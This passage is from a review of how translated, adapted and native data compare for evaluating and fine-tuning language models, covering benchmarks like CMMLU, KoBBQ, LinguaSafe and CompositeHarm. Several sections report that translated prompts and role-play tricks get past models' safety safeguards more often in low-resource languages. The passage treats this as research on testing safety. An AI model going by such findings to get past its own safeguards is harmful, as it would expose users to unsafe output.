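| MMLU (exam subjects) | Google Translate | 0.47 |

The choice of questions seems to matter much more than the quality of the translation. Replacing the American questions with Chinese ones raised the correlation by about 0.2. Human translation raised it by only 0.014 in Chinese, and by no more than 0.028 in any of the four other languages Wu and colleagues tested. They still take the difference between the last two rows as a sign that good translation matters.

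In the table, the translated mathematics and science tests matched the votes more closely than the Chinese exams did, so local tests aren't always better. The researchers suggest that reasoning depends less on language. Translating a sum into Chinese doesn't change its answer, but a translated question about American law has little to do with what a Chinese user might ask.

The evidence for CMMLU's advantage also comes from one test in one language. The correlation of 0.47 is based on only 30 models, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

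Thellmann and colleagues also object that the review did not control for the models' general strength. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so CMMLU might match the votes more closely because it better separates strong models from weak ones, for example by being harder, and not because its questions are Chinese.

### Predicting local scores from translated ones

Thellmann and colleagues asked whether a model's score on translated MMLU helps predict its score on a local test, after controlling for the model's size and command of the language.

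The study tested 29 models, with between 0.4 billion and 123 billion parameters, on a machine-translated MMLU and one or two local tests in each of Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. Some of the local tests cover ordinary school and professional subjects. Skolprov, for example, draws on Sweden's university entrance test and its licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists. Other tests are about the country itself, such as the Danish citizenship and residence tests, quizzes from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, and SwedishFacts, which covers Swedish people and events.

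For each local test, the researchers first fitted this equation:

local score = *a* + *b* × log(model size) + *c* × reading score + error

The reading score comes from a comprehension test in the same language. A second equation adds the term *d* × translated MMLU score. The first equation leaves some of the variation between models unexplained, and the last column of the table gives the share of it that the added term explains.

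| Local test | Culturally sensitive questions | Ranking agreement with translated MMLU | Variation explained by size and reading | Share of the rest explained by translated MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish exams) | 14% | 0.89 | 86% | 89% |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian exams) | 69% | 0.87 | 89% | 69% |
| NRK quizzes (Norwegian) | 86% | 0.85 | 93% | 62% |
| Exam-ET (Estonian school exams) | 45% | 0.88 | 95% | 53% |
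| INCLUDE (Estonian exams) | 17% | 0.72 | 82% | 32% |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 95% | 0.82 | 95% | 18% |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | 35% | 5% |

The third column uses Kendall's tau, which measures how often two tests rank a pair of models in the same order. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.89 means the tests agree on roughly 95% of pairs, and 0.51 means roughly 75%.

Models' scores on translated MMLU predict their scores on Swedish professional exams well, but hardly predict their knowledge of Sweden. Thellmann and colleagues call the evidence robust for the first four tests, because translated MMLU still helped predict scores when they left out any one of the 17 model families. They call the evidence marginal for the next two tests and find no significant contribution from translated MMLU for SwedishFacts.

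The share of culturally sensitive questions does not explain the whole pattern. The Norwegian quizzes are full of local material, yet translated MMLU predicted scores on them fairly well. The researchers think the strength of the prediction depends on how much the local test overlaps in content with MMLU. SwedishFacts also differs from the others in format, because models have to write an answer instead of choosing one, and the study cannot separate the effects of format and content. The Danish tests are multiple-choice but also gave a weak result, which suggests that content is at least part of the reason.

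The study neither supports nor weakens the Chinese result, because it predicts scores on local tests rather than human votes, covers only European languages, and doesn't include CMMLU. All its translations come from DeepL.

Even the strong results give little evidence about whether a translated test would work in a training experiment. The largest of the 29 models is about 300 times the size of the smallest, so most tests would rank them similarly. A researcher comparing two versions of one model is looking for a much smaller difference. Skolprov and translated MMLU ranked the same five models highest, but their top threes shared only one model.

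### Whose culture a question tests

A developer might keep the translated test and look at its cultural questions separately. Global MMLU, which covers 42 languages, has labels for this purpose. In a labelled set of 2,850 questions, about 28% count as culturally sensitive, meaning they depend on knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. According to Thellmann and colleagues, the Global MMLU paper found that model rankings shifted when only these questions were counted.

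The shift was small among the 29 models in the Nordic and Baltic study. Their rankings on the sensitive questions agreed with their rankings on the rest at 0.91 to 0.94, which is higher than the agreement between translated MMLU and any of the local tests.

Part of the reason may be that the questions are about another culture. Under the labelling instructions that Thellmann and colleagues developed from Global MMLU's labels, American states, miles and pounds, and philosophers such as Kant and Mill all count as cultural cues. A question about an American state that has been translated into Swedish tests cultural knowledge, but of the United States rather than Sweden. Labels like these can show how American a test is, but the test still lacks questions about Sweden.

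MultiLoKo compares questions collected locally for 31 languages with human and machine translations. For some combinations of model and language, accuracy on the local and translated questions differed by more than 20 percentage points, though the typical gap was smaller. Part of the difference could come from one set of questions being harder, just as the hexagon question is easier in German.

### Turning an American bias test into a Korean one

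A foreign question mostly wastes space in a knowledge test, but it can give a false result in a test of social bias, because stereotypes differ between countries. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) had to decide what to do with each item when they adapted BBQ, an American bias test, for South Korea in *KoBBQ*.

A BBQ item describes two people from different groups and asks which one did something that fits a stereotype. The short version doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the person from the stereotyped group shows bias. A longer version adds the missing facts, which sometimes fit the stereotype and sometimes contradict it.

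Four Korean researchers sorted the templates behind the American items into those to keep, modify or remove. They also wrote new ones.

| Decision | American item | Korean item |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, with local details | A grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber outside Walmart. Who was uncomfortable using the phone? | The same scene with Kakao Taxi outside E-Mart, a Korean chain |
| Modify the group | Two new employees fill in tax forms. Who is an undocumented immigrant? (The stereotype targets Latinos.) | The same scene, with groups that Koreans associate with illegal immigration |
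| Remove | Two families live near the sound of gunshots. Which family owns guns? (The stereotype targets Americans.) | None |
| Write anew | None | Two people clean their shared home. Who works slowly? (The stereotype targets people from Chungcheong province.) |

For each item that was kept or modified, a professional translator corrected a machine translation and replaced details that would seem odd in Korea, such as changing rugby to basketball. The translator also changed "dark hair" to "bleached hair", because most Koreans have dark hair and the original phrase would not set anyone apart.

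The researchers then checked their judgment with a survey. For each stereotype, 100 South Koreans said whether it exists in their country and which group it targets. The researchers dropped an item if more than half of the respondents knew of no such stereotype, or if the answers did not point clearly enough to one group. The finished test has 268 templates, which expand into 76,048 items.

Some stereotypes are reversed in Korea. BBQ links drug use to poor people, while Koreans link it to rich people. If BBQ were translated literally, a model that had absorbed the Korean prejudice might never blame the poor person and so appear unbiased.

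Most of the models that Jin and colleagues tested showed high bias on the newly written items, and KoBBQ gave clearly different results from a machine-translated BBQ. Because KoBBQ has both better translations and different content, the comparison supports the procedure as a whole but does not show which part matters most.

The procedure combines what survey researchers call adoption, adaptation and assembly, so only the kept items allow a fairly direct comparison between Korean and English. A higher overall score in Korean could mean only that the new items are better at provoking bias.

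### A safety test with items of three origins

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents about 45,000 safety items in 12 languages, some translated from English, some transcreated and some native. It could have shown whether native items expose more failures than translated ones.

The native items come from online forums, social media and other sources that native speakers helped to find. The researchers used two guard models to pick out the harmful ones. Filtering this way saves work, but it may remove local harms that guard models don't recognize, which are the most important ones to include in a local test.

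To transcreate an item, the researchers machine-translated it, had a language model score the translation and list its errors, and had a model rewrite any version that scored too low. Human reviewers then corrected the output. In a sample, this reduced the share of items with errors from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay.

The instructions allowed the model to make a request more harmful but never less so. This rule was there because, when the builders of an earlier test used ChatGPT as a translator, it refused some unsafe material and altered some unsafe answers, as Mustafa and Wu (2026) note in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*. But the rule also means that a Malay item may be more harmful than its English original, so a model that fails only in Malay may not have faced the same test in both languages.

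Ning and colleagues report results by language and by type of harm, but not by origin. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had a vulnerability score of 47 in Bengali and 35 in English, where lower is safer. These figures don't show whether native Bengali items produced higher scores than translated ones. The dataset is public, so anyone who knows each item's origin could run the comparison.

LinguaSafe's published results do not show that native tests consistently reveal weaknesses that translated ones miss, although Mustafa and Wu cite it as evidence for this in their review of 37 benchmarks. Their other example, the Indonesian test IndoSafety, supports the claim better. Models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often when the prompts were in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese or Minangkabau. A translator working from English would probably have produced only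 the formal version. IndoSafety also has seven categories of harm specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the state philosophy.

Evidence from China is harder to interpret. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 53% of the prompts in FLAMES, a test based partly on Chinese values, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese-language tests. Mustafa and Wu attribute the gap partly to cultural content, but FLAMES's prompts are also more devious, which alone might explain most of the difference.

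### The same request in several languages

Translated tests are much better than locally written ones at showing whether a model treats the same request differently in different languages. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) describes M-ALERT, which tests models on the same prompts in several languages. Llama 3.1 was safe on 98.7% of prompts overall, but on prompts about propaganda it was safe 96.5% of the time in German and only 55% in English. The researchers checked the examples by hand and ruled out faulty translation. Separately written German and English tests would not have exposed this gap so clearly, because the German prompts might just have been easier.

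Differences between languages also matter when developers try to make a model safer. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) tested small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 in English and Italian, and found that most were less safe in Italian. Safety training in English sometimes failed to carry over to Italian and made some models worse. Training in both languages repeatedly underperformed other methods, while adding safety instructions to the prompt generally helped. A developer who tested only in English would have missed these differences. *Mind the Language Gap* (2026) offers a collection of Italian Wikipedia pages on sensitive topics, which developers can use to build tests from content originally written in Italian.

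CompositeHarm shows how many questions a translated test can leave unanswered. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 280 harmful English prompts into five Indian languages and had student reviewers correct the translations. Another language model judged three models' answers. The table gives the averages, and its last column shows what remains.

| Language | Refused | Gave a harmful answer | Neither |
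|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Harmful answers were more than four times as common in Gujarati and Kannada as in English. That is a serious warning about these three models, even if the judge made some mistakes.

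Shukla and colleagues' explanations are less convincing. They argue that safety declines with distance from English, but Gujarati, which is related to Hindi and Marathi, has results similar to those of Kannada, which belongs to a different language family. They also say that answers that are neither refusals nor harmful become more common outside English, but their own average for such answers is 56% in both English and Gujarati.

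The researchers mainly conclude that, after translation, trick wording gets past a model's safeguards more easily than a plain harmful request does. Half of their prompts use tricks such as role-play, and the other half describe harms in a realistic context. They acknowledge that the second half contributed little to the refusal and harm figures and mostly produced confused answers. For example, one Kannada request for a phishing email got a reply about the Kannada language and the region's silk and sandalwood. The reply was harmless, but the model probably hadn't understood the request.

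CompositeHarm contains no items originally written in an Indian language, so it can't show how models handle a local slur or rumour. Adapting its prompts to local culture might not have changed the results much. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares how models internally represent literal and culturally localized prompts in languages with little digital text. Within a language, the two kinds had similar representations, and both were only weakly connected to the patterns that go with safe behaviour in English. The first problem may be that safety training hardly reaches these languages, and a literal test is enough to discover that. The evidence is correlational, and prompts with similar representations can still get different answers.

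### Matching the test to the question

A developer who wants to know whether a refusal that works in English also works in Kannada needs the same test prompts in both languages. Literal translation works if the request makes sense in both places, as a request for help with a burglary does. A bilingual reviewer should check the translations, because a garbled prompt can make a model look safer or less safe than it is.

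Finding local failures requires test items written by people who know the place. Translated prompts contain hardly any local harms, so they can't be used to test, for instance, the prediction that translated safety data covers global harms better than local ones. Scores on local items can be used to compare two models in the same language, which is what a training experiment needs, but not to rank languages.

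An adapted test can partly serve both to compare languages and to find local problems if its builders record whether and how they changed each item. KoBBQ sorts its items into categories, so researchers can compare languages on the items it kept and look for Korean biases with the others. LinguaSafe also has a mixture of items but reports only combined scores.

If a model trained on native data outperforms one trained on translated data even on a translated test, the advantage is probably real. If the two models tie, the test may have failed to detect a difference. Using different translation systems for the training data and the test at least reduces the risk that both contain the same mistakes.

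Locally written tests can also favour one model over another. If the few volunteers who write a language's training data, as in Aya, also write the test, a model trained on their work may score well just because it has learned their habits. Different people should write the test.

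## Experiments with translated, adapted and native instruction data

Flaws in a translated dataset matter to a developer only if they affect the model trained on it, and there is a serious argument that most of them won't. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a language model gets nearly all its knowledge from its first, long stage of training and that fine-tuning on instructions mostly teaches it what form an answer should take. If so, a clumsy Hindi translation about Thanksgiving is still useful for fine-tuning, because it shows the model how to give a direct, orderly answer in Hindi. The model can learn about Diwali from Hindi web pages in the first stage.

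How reassuring this is depends on what "form" includes. If it means only an answer's general template, flaws in translation should hardly matter. If it also covers word choice and tone, translationese would do the most damage during fine-tuning, while knowledge would be fairly safe. The second reading fits the prediction that literal translation preserves knowledge better than manner.

### Equal amounts of native and translated data

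Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, tested whether translated data is good enough for instruction tuning. They knew of no earlier systematic comparison of translated and native data. Their native data consisted of 3,854 Spanish, 423 Russian and 3,944 Chinese items from Aya. For each language, they drew the same number of items from Aya's English part and translated them twice, once with Google Translate and once with Cohere's language model Command R. They then fine-tuned eight models separately on each dataset: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and 7B, and five sizes of Qwen1.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. All date from 2023 or early 2024 and are far weaker than current models.

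The largest gap between training on native and translated data appeared on 50 open questions that people had translated from English. GPT-4 Turbo scored each answer from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 250 points. Gemma 7B averaged 216.5 points across the three languages after training on native data, or about 4.3 per answer. After training on the two translated versions, it averaged 150.0 and 157.3, or about 3 per answer.

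No such gap appeared in school mathematics, where the same model solved 32.5% of the problems after native training and 33.6% or 36.8% after translated training. Scores on translated MMLU were also similar for most models.

These results seem to fit the prediction about knowledge and manner very well, but the gap on open questions nearly disappears when either the judge or the questions change. The table shows Gemma 7B's scores out of 250.

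| Open questions | Judge | Native data | Translated by Command R | Translated by Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | GPT-4 Turbo | 216.5 | 150.0 | 157.3 |
| Translated from English | Command R+ | 178.7 | 171.0 | 176.0 |
| Written in the test language | GPT-4 Turbo | 206.3 | 204.5 | 198.2 |
| Written in the test language | Command R+ | 178.8 | 172.3 | 181.3 |

This is strange, because native training should help most with questions that speakers of the language wrote. On those questions, GPT-4 Turbo even gave the largest model, Qwen1.5 14B, higher scores after translated training than after native training. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the judge models on translated data, but they could not check. No people rated the answers, so the 60-point gap is weak evidence that users would notice a difference.

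XQuAD is a reading test scored without a judge. The model answers a question from a short passage, and a program compares its answer with the correct one. Qwen1.5 7B matched the correct answer exactly 34.9% of the time after training on native data, and 24.9% or 22.0% after training on translated data. The gap remained when any answer containing the correct words counted, with scores of 57.0%, 42.4% and 45.4% respectively, so it can't be explained by models losing points for adding a few polite words.

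XQuAD is itself a translation from English, which makes the native advantage more convincing.

### Did native data help, or did translated data hurt?

Chen and colleagues repeated the training with a learning rate 100 times lower, so each step changed the model much less. For Qwen1.5 7B, nearly all the differences in scores between the datasets disappeared. With each of the three datasets, it scored about 59% or 60% on the looser XQuAD measure and about 72% on CMMLU, the test made from Chinese exams.

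At the ordinary learning rate, the model had scored 72.3% on CMMLU with native data and 68.4% or 67.6% with translated data. Compared with the lightly trained model, native data barely raised the score, and translated data lowered it by about four points. The pattern is stronger on XQuAD. This fits the hypothesis that fine-tuning adds little knowledge, but also suggests that poor data can make it harder for a model to use the knowledge it has.

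The pattern does not hold for every model. Llama 2 improved on XQuAD with ordinary training on any of the datasets, most of all with the native one. Three models that have hardly changed will also score alike, so a very low learning rate may avoid the harm of translated data only because the models learn less overall.

The researchers also trained models on eight languages at once. This closed some of the gaps on exam questions, but most of the gap on XQuAD remained.

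They report that on tasks where models write their own answers, the native advantage was larger for models that scored higher. If so, the advantage might be even larger in today's models. But they correlated each native score with the same score minus the translated one. A native score that is high by luck raises both numbers, so some correlation would appear even if stronger models gained nothing extra.

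### Translating there and back

A translated English item differs from a native Chinese one in its wording, which has been through a translation system, and in its subject, which an English speaker chose. To separate these differences, Chen and colleagues used round-trip translation. They put the native Chinese and Russian items into English and then back into their original languages. An Igbo item about the New Yam festival, for example, would come back in worse Igbo but still be about the festival.

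If the round-trip data does worse than the native data, translation errors are the likely cause, because the content is the same. If it does better than data translated from English, the content is probably the cause, because both went through a translation system. The next table averages the scores of the five larger models for which the researchers highlight this comparison. The Russian test, TyDi QA, uses questions that Russian speakers wrote about articles, and its score measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

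| Training data | Who chose the content | Chinese exams (CMMLU) | Russian questions (TyDi QA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | Native speakers | 59.4 | 31.0 |
| Round trip, Google | Native speakers | 58.6 | 29.4 |
| Round trip, Command R | Native speakers | 58.1 | 28.8 |
| Translated, Google | English speakers | 56.2 | 27.1 |
| Translated, Command R | English speakers | 56.5 | 30.1 |

On the Chinese exams, translating native data out of Chinese and back lowered scores by about one point, and starting from English content lowered them by about two more. The round-trip data beat the data translated from English for all five models with both translation systems. Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge probably does more harm than translation errors, and the Chinese results support that conclusion.

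The Russian results are inconclusive. The round-trip data did better for four of the five models when Google Translate produced it, but worse for three of the five when Command R did. The Russian training set had only 423 items, and the paper doesn't show how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs.

The result calls for caution for two further reasons. Chinese and English volunteers may have written items that differ in length, kind of task and style of answer. A round trip preserves these differences, so the two-point gap could come from any of them as well as from local knowledge. CMMLU is also a multiple-choice test, so a model cannot lose points for stilted prose. Chen and colleagues did not try the round-trip data on open questions, where damaged wording would matter most. Their experiment therefore shows only that content can matter more than wording on an exam.

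### Making requests natural, then local

Most builders cannot get thousands of native items, so it is useful to know how far rewritten translations can make up for the shortage. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora and colleagues tested this with their rewritten requests in 12 European languages. Gemma 3 27B rewrote the requests and also served as the teacher. It produced the natural and culturally adapted versions, as well as one with harder tasks. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere separately on the plain translations and on each rewritten version, along with a portion of other, mostly English data.

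Because the teacher also wrote every answer in the target language, the experiment tests only the effect of changing requests.

| Requests | Global MMLU | Local exams (INCLUDE) | School mathematics | Wins in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 52.5% | 47.0% | 56.2% | (baseline) |
| Made natural | 53.1% | 46.9% | 56.5% | 63.8% |
| Natural, then culturally adapted | 57.9% | 50.8% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
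| Natural, then made harder | 54.5% | 51.2% | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Half adapted, half harder | 57.2% | 51.8% | 67.3% | 66.9% |

The last column shows how often an LLM judge preferred a model's writing to that of the model trained on plain translations.

Natural wording barely changed the exam scores but improved the creative writing, which fits the idea that wording affects style more than knowledge. It also hurt some results in languages that the models handle poorly. In Welsh, the share of mathematics problems solved fell from 35.0% to 29.5% after the requests were made more natural, but rose to 45.6% after cultural adaptation.

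Cultural adaptation seems to have raised scores much more. The average score on Global MMLU was almost five points higher than with the natural version, and the mathematics score was more than nine points higher. But it is hard to see why cultural changes, such as replacing Thanksgiving with a German holiday, would improve a model's arithmetic.

### What else the rewriting changed

Adaptation may also have made requests clearer. For example, one user asked how Thai ginger differs from regular ginger. The German adaptation asks more specifically how it differs from the ginger usually sold in shops "here". The teacher model can give a better answer to a clearer request, and the smaller model may learn something general from that answer.

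The measurements give this explanation little support. Answers to adapted requests averaged 2,352 characters, slightly fewer than the 2,451 for answers to plain translations. The teacher model also served as the LLM judge, and it rated the two sets almost equally for quality and difficulty. These measures don't show how the adapted data might have been better for teaching mathematics.

Results in English raise more doubt about the role of culture. Mora and colleagues adapted no English requests, but English mathematics scores rose from 74.5% to 84.0% when requests in the other 12 languages were adapted. On a set of difficult chat requests, the model trained on natural wording beat the baseline in 80% of English comparisons, but in only 52% to 60% of comparisons in the 12 languages whose requests had changed. Skills can carry over from one language to another, but this pattern also suggests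 that the baseline model was unusually weak in some way unrelated to local culture. The paper reports no repeated training runs that could rule this out.

The mathematics scores may have a smaller problem too, because their decimals suggest that the researchers tested the baseline on 200 problems per language and the culturally adapted model on 250. If the larger set includes the smaller one, the extra 50 problems could not account for the whole rise, even if the adapted model had solved every one. The harder requests also raised the score by about nine points, apparently on the same 200 problems as the baseline.

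Those harder requests are the best available check on the cultural explanation, because they were made more difficult without any instruction to adapt them to local culture. The ginger question, for instance, was rewritten to ask for an essay of at least 500 words with a table and five sources. Answers to the harder requests were on average more than twice as long, so the model had much more text to learn from. Training on them raised scores on local exams by 4.2 points, compared with 3.8 for cultural adaptation.

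Results were similar on Global MMLU questions that depend on cultural knowledge. Cultural adaptation raised accuracy on them from 60.5% to 67.0%, and on other questions only from 67.7% to 70.0%. The larger gain is probably not a cultural effect, because harder requests raised accuracy on the cultural questions almost as much, to 66.6%. The test had only 200 questions of each kind, available in English, German and Spanish. Many of the cultural questions are also about the United States, and adding a German holiday to the training data, for example, is unlikely to help a model answer them.

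The experiment shows that having a strong model rewrite the requests in a translated dataset can improve it a good deal, but not that the local references produced the improvement. Researchers could test this by rewriting one set of requests for clarity while keeping every foreign reference, then comparing it with the culturally adapted set.

### Idiomatic language after tuning

In *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly – and Forgotten Quickly*, Kunz (2026) tested whether translated instructions change a model's preference for natural-sounding language, which none of the tests above directly measures. Models tuned on instructions machine-translated from English rapidly lost their preference for idiomatic Swedish.

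This is a problem for the reassuring version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The models had learned the preference slowly, from large amounts of text, yet a much shorter period of tuning weakened it, as one would expect if the form that tuning teaches includes idiom.

Results are less consistent for released models. Kunz and colleagues compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. One test used sentence pairs from a book about translated-sounding Swedish, keeping only pairs of equal length in which annotators agreed that the idiomatic version was clearly better. A Llama 3 model that AI Sweden had trained further on Scandinavian text chose the idiomatic sentence in 81.3% of pairs before instruction tuning and 59.0% afterwards. The score fell for six of the eight models, including all four sizes of Gemma 3.

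On the researchers' own 600 pairs of film and television lines, the figure rose for six of the eight models, mostly by two or three points. It fell for the other two, including the AI Sweden model, which dropped from 56.7% to 52.8%. Developers also tune their models on different data, so neither comparison can isolate the effect of translated instructions. Kunz's experiment, which used machine-translated instructions, is better evidence of that effect, but it covers only Swedish and measures preferences rather than the models' own writing.

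### Leaving some things untranslated

Some instruction data contains material that should not be translated. Code, for example, stops working if a translation system turns its commands into Hindi. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, told Llama 3.1 405B to translate the ordinary text and leave code, web addresses, mathematical symbols and tables unchanged. These instructions amount to a short translation brief. The model also translated each request or answer as a whole, whereas standard translation systems, according to the researchers, typically work line by line.

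A team at NVIDIA compared selective translation with ordinary translation by Google. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Hindi model on 200,000 English items plus varying amounts of Hindi data.

| Hindi data added to the English | Open questions (1–5) | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.71 | 30.1% | 44.2% |
| 20,000 items, selective | 4.12 | 38.7% | 45.4% |
| 20,000 items, ordinary | 4.02 | 36.3% | 43.8% |
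| 200,000 items, selective | 4.18 | 43.4% | 43.8% |
| 200,000 items, ordinary | 4.05 | 44.5% | 46.6% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that selective translation consistently works better than ordinary translation. With 20,000 to 100,000 Hindi items, it did better on all four of their tests, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point. With 200,000 items, ordinary translation did better on three of the four. The smaller sets contained only translations that another model had given top marks, while the largest set was unfiltered, so the reversal could be due to the amount of data, its quality or chance.

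Having some Hindi data mattered much more than how the team translated it. Adding 20,000 selectively translated items raised the mathematics score by almost nine points. The English data also mattered: training on the same Hindi items without it gave scores of only 29.5% in mathematics and 36.6% in following instructions.

The team also tried discarding about half of the translated data as imperfect, both for fine-tuning and for a later round of DPO. Models trained on all the data scored about as well as those trained on the filtered half, and followed instructions somewhat better. This is the best support here for the view that translation flaws hardly matter, but the scores mostly reflect whether a model solves a problem or obeys a checkable instruction. An LLM judge also scored fluency and found almost no difference, but such judges may not notice stilted Hindi. The study had no native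 training data, so it can't show how far even the best translation falls short of it.

### How the predictions fare

Literal translation was expected to preserve knowledge better than manner, and the prediction about knowledge holds up fairly well. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, translated data matched native data in mathematics and came close on translated MMLU, but fell about three points behind on Chinese exams.

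Testing the half of the prediction about manner requires native speakers to rate open-ended writing by models trained on native and on literally translated data. None of these studies did that. Kunz's Swedish results point in the predicted direction, and so does a small human evaluation in *The Art of Asking*, which used 80 creative writing prompts in German and Spanish. Raters favoured the model trained on a mixture of adapted and harder requests over the one trained on plain translations. When they did, they most often faulted the other model's text for its grammar and fluency. But the two models' training requests differed in content and difficulty as well as wording, and the teacher model had written both sets of answers directly in the target language.

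Adapted data was expected to do better than literal translation, but worse than native data, on questions that local people wrote about their own society. Cultural adaptation raised scores on local exams by 3.8 points. But these exams cover many ordinary academic and professional subjects, and harder requests raised the scores just as much. No study compared adapted data with native data, so it is still unknown whether adapted data performs as well. Researchers cannot find out by combining the results of Chen and colleagues with those of Mora and colleagues, because the two teams used different models and amounts of data, and Spanish was the only target language they shared.

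A direct test would be to train separate copies of one current model on equal amounts of literal, adapted, round-trip and native data. Native speakers would write the answers for the native set, because a teacher model's style could mask the differences between sets. The other sets would use translated or adapted answers. Other native speakers would then rate each copy's writing without knowing its training data. Aya already has native items in 65 languages, so most of the work would be adapting the data carefully and rating the writing.

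## Whether preferences survive translation

Builders who reuse English labels on translated preference pairs assume that translation harms both answers about equally, so the better answer stays better. One hypothesis to test is that these labels hold when one answer is better because it is correct, and fail more often when the answers differ in tone, directness or fit with local norms.

### When the original label still holds

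Developers commonly train reward models with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them two at a time. Each answer has a score, r, and the chance that a reader prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. DPO uses the same formula, but scores an answer by how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under the frozen copy of the model.

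Suppose that translation lowers A's score by c_A and B's by c_B. In the new language, the difference between the scores is:

(r_A − c_A) − (r_B − c_B) = (r_A − r_B) − (c_A − c_B)

The first term on the right is the original margin, and the second is how much more A lost than B. If both lost the same amount, the second term is zero and the probability does not change, however large the loss. If A lost more, the margin shrinks. The label on A stays correct as long as A's extra loss is smaller than the original margin.

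Suppose two notes decline a colleague's wedding invitation. Note A contains a joke and scores 1.2 with English readers, while note B is plain and scores 0.7.

| Version | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that a reader prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| English original | 1.2 | 0.7 | 62% |
| Translation costs both notes 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 62% |
| Translation costs A 0.8 and B 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 45% |

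In the last row, the joke no longer works in translation, and the label that marks A as better is now wrong. If A had started at 2.7, the same losses would have lowered its chance of being preferred from 88% to 79%, and the label would still have been correct.

These scores are invented, and the formula simplifies how people choose. It gives each answer one score for all readers, so it can't represent an audience where half love the joke and half find it rude. The losses also combine damage done by the translator with differences in taste between the original readers and the new ones, and a better translation would reduce only the damage.

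The label is noisy even before translation, since only 62% of English readers would choose A. Two English readers judging this pair independently would agree 53% of the time, while an English reader and a reader of the damaged translation would agree 49% of the time. Because these rates are so close, one new annotator can't show whether the label on a close pair has flipped. Builders who have native speakers judge a translated dataset again also need a second group of English speakers to judge the originals, to measure how much disagreement to expect without translation.

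### Which pairs are at risk

Translation is most likely to reverse a preference when the two responses are close in quality, because a small loss that affects one more than the other is enough. Dataset builders can remove many of these pairs by keeping only those on which several English annotators agreed.

That filter does not protect pairs in which one answer was preferred for its wording. English readers may strongly prefer a funny note or a tactful refusal, so the pair looks safe, but translation can remove the whole advantage. If an answer was preferred because its sum is correct and the other's is not, a competent translator can hardly change which is better.

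Losses of this kind also tend to be systematic. Random translation errors hurt the better answer in some pairs and the worse answer in others, so their effects partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. But if a translation system loses the humor in nearly every joke, answers that were preferred for their humor are still labeled as better, and the model may learn that Hindi speakers enjoy puns that don't work.

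There is little direct evidence about tone. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to factual errors, a lead annotator labelled English translations of models' answers for pushback and affirmation. Native speakers then checked the labels against the original answers and sometimes changed them. Both German annotators refused to count some adjectives as praise, including *praxisnah*, whose English translation, "practical", had seemed like praise. So an answer that sounds flattering in one language may sound descriptive in another. But the study had only two annotators per language, drawn from the research team and its acquaintances, and they labelled single lines rather than choosing between answers.

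### Native speakers check translated labels

In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested translated labels on people. They used Google Translate to put an English test for reward models into 23 languages, with about 2,900 preference pairs in each. Half the pairs test reasoning, a quarter test safety, and the rest are ordinary or difficult chat requests. They removed items that only make sense in English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon".

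They then showed native speakers a sample of the translated pairs, with the two answers in random order, and asked which was better. The table shows how often the speakers' choices matched the original labels.

| Language | Before filtering and corrections | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

Gureja and colleagues conclude that their process preserved the original preferences. The first column is the better evidence for this, even though it includes some items they later removed. Most disagreements were about safety items, where an annotator had chosen a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators, and settled the labels according to what the items were meant to test. The second column therefore partly measures whether annotators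 accepted a rule once someone had explained it.

This procedure assumes that a safety label records a policy rather than a preference. That is reasonable if a developer has decided that the model must refuse certain requests, because the decision doesn't depend on whether Spanish speakers like the refusal. But then the label applies in Spanish because the developer decided it does, and agreement from native speakers doesn't test whether it is correct. If the label is instead supposed to record what people prefer, an annotator who prefers the harmful answer has not made an error.

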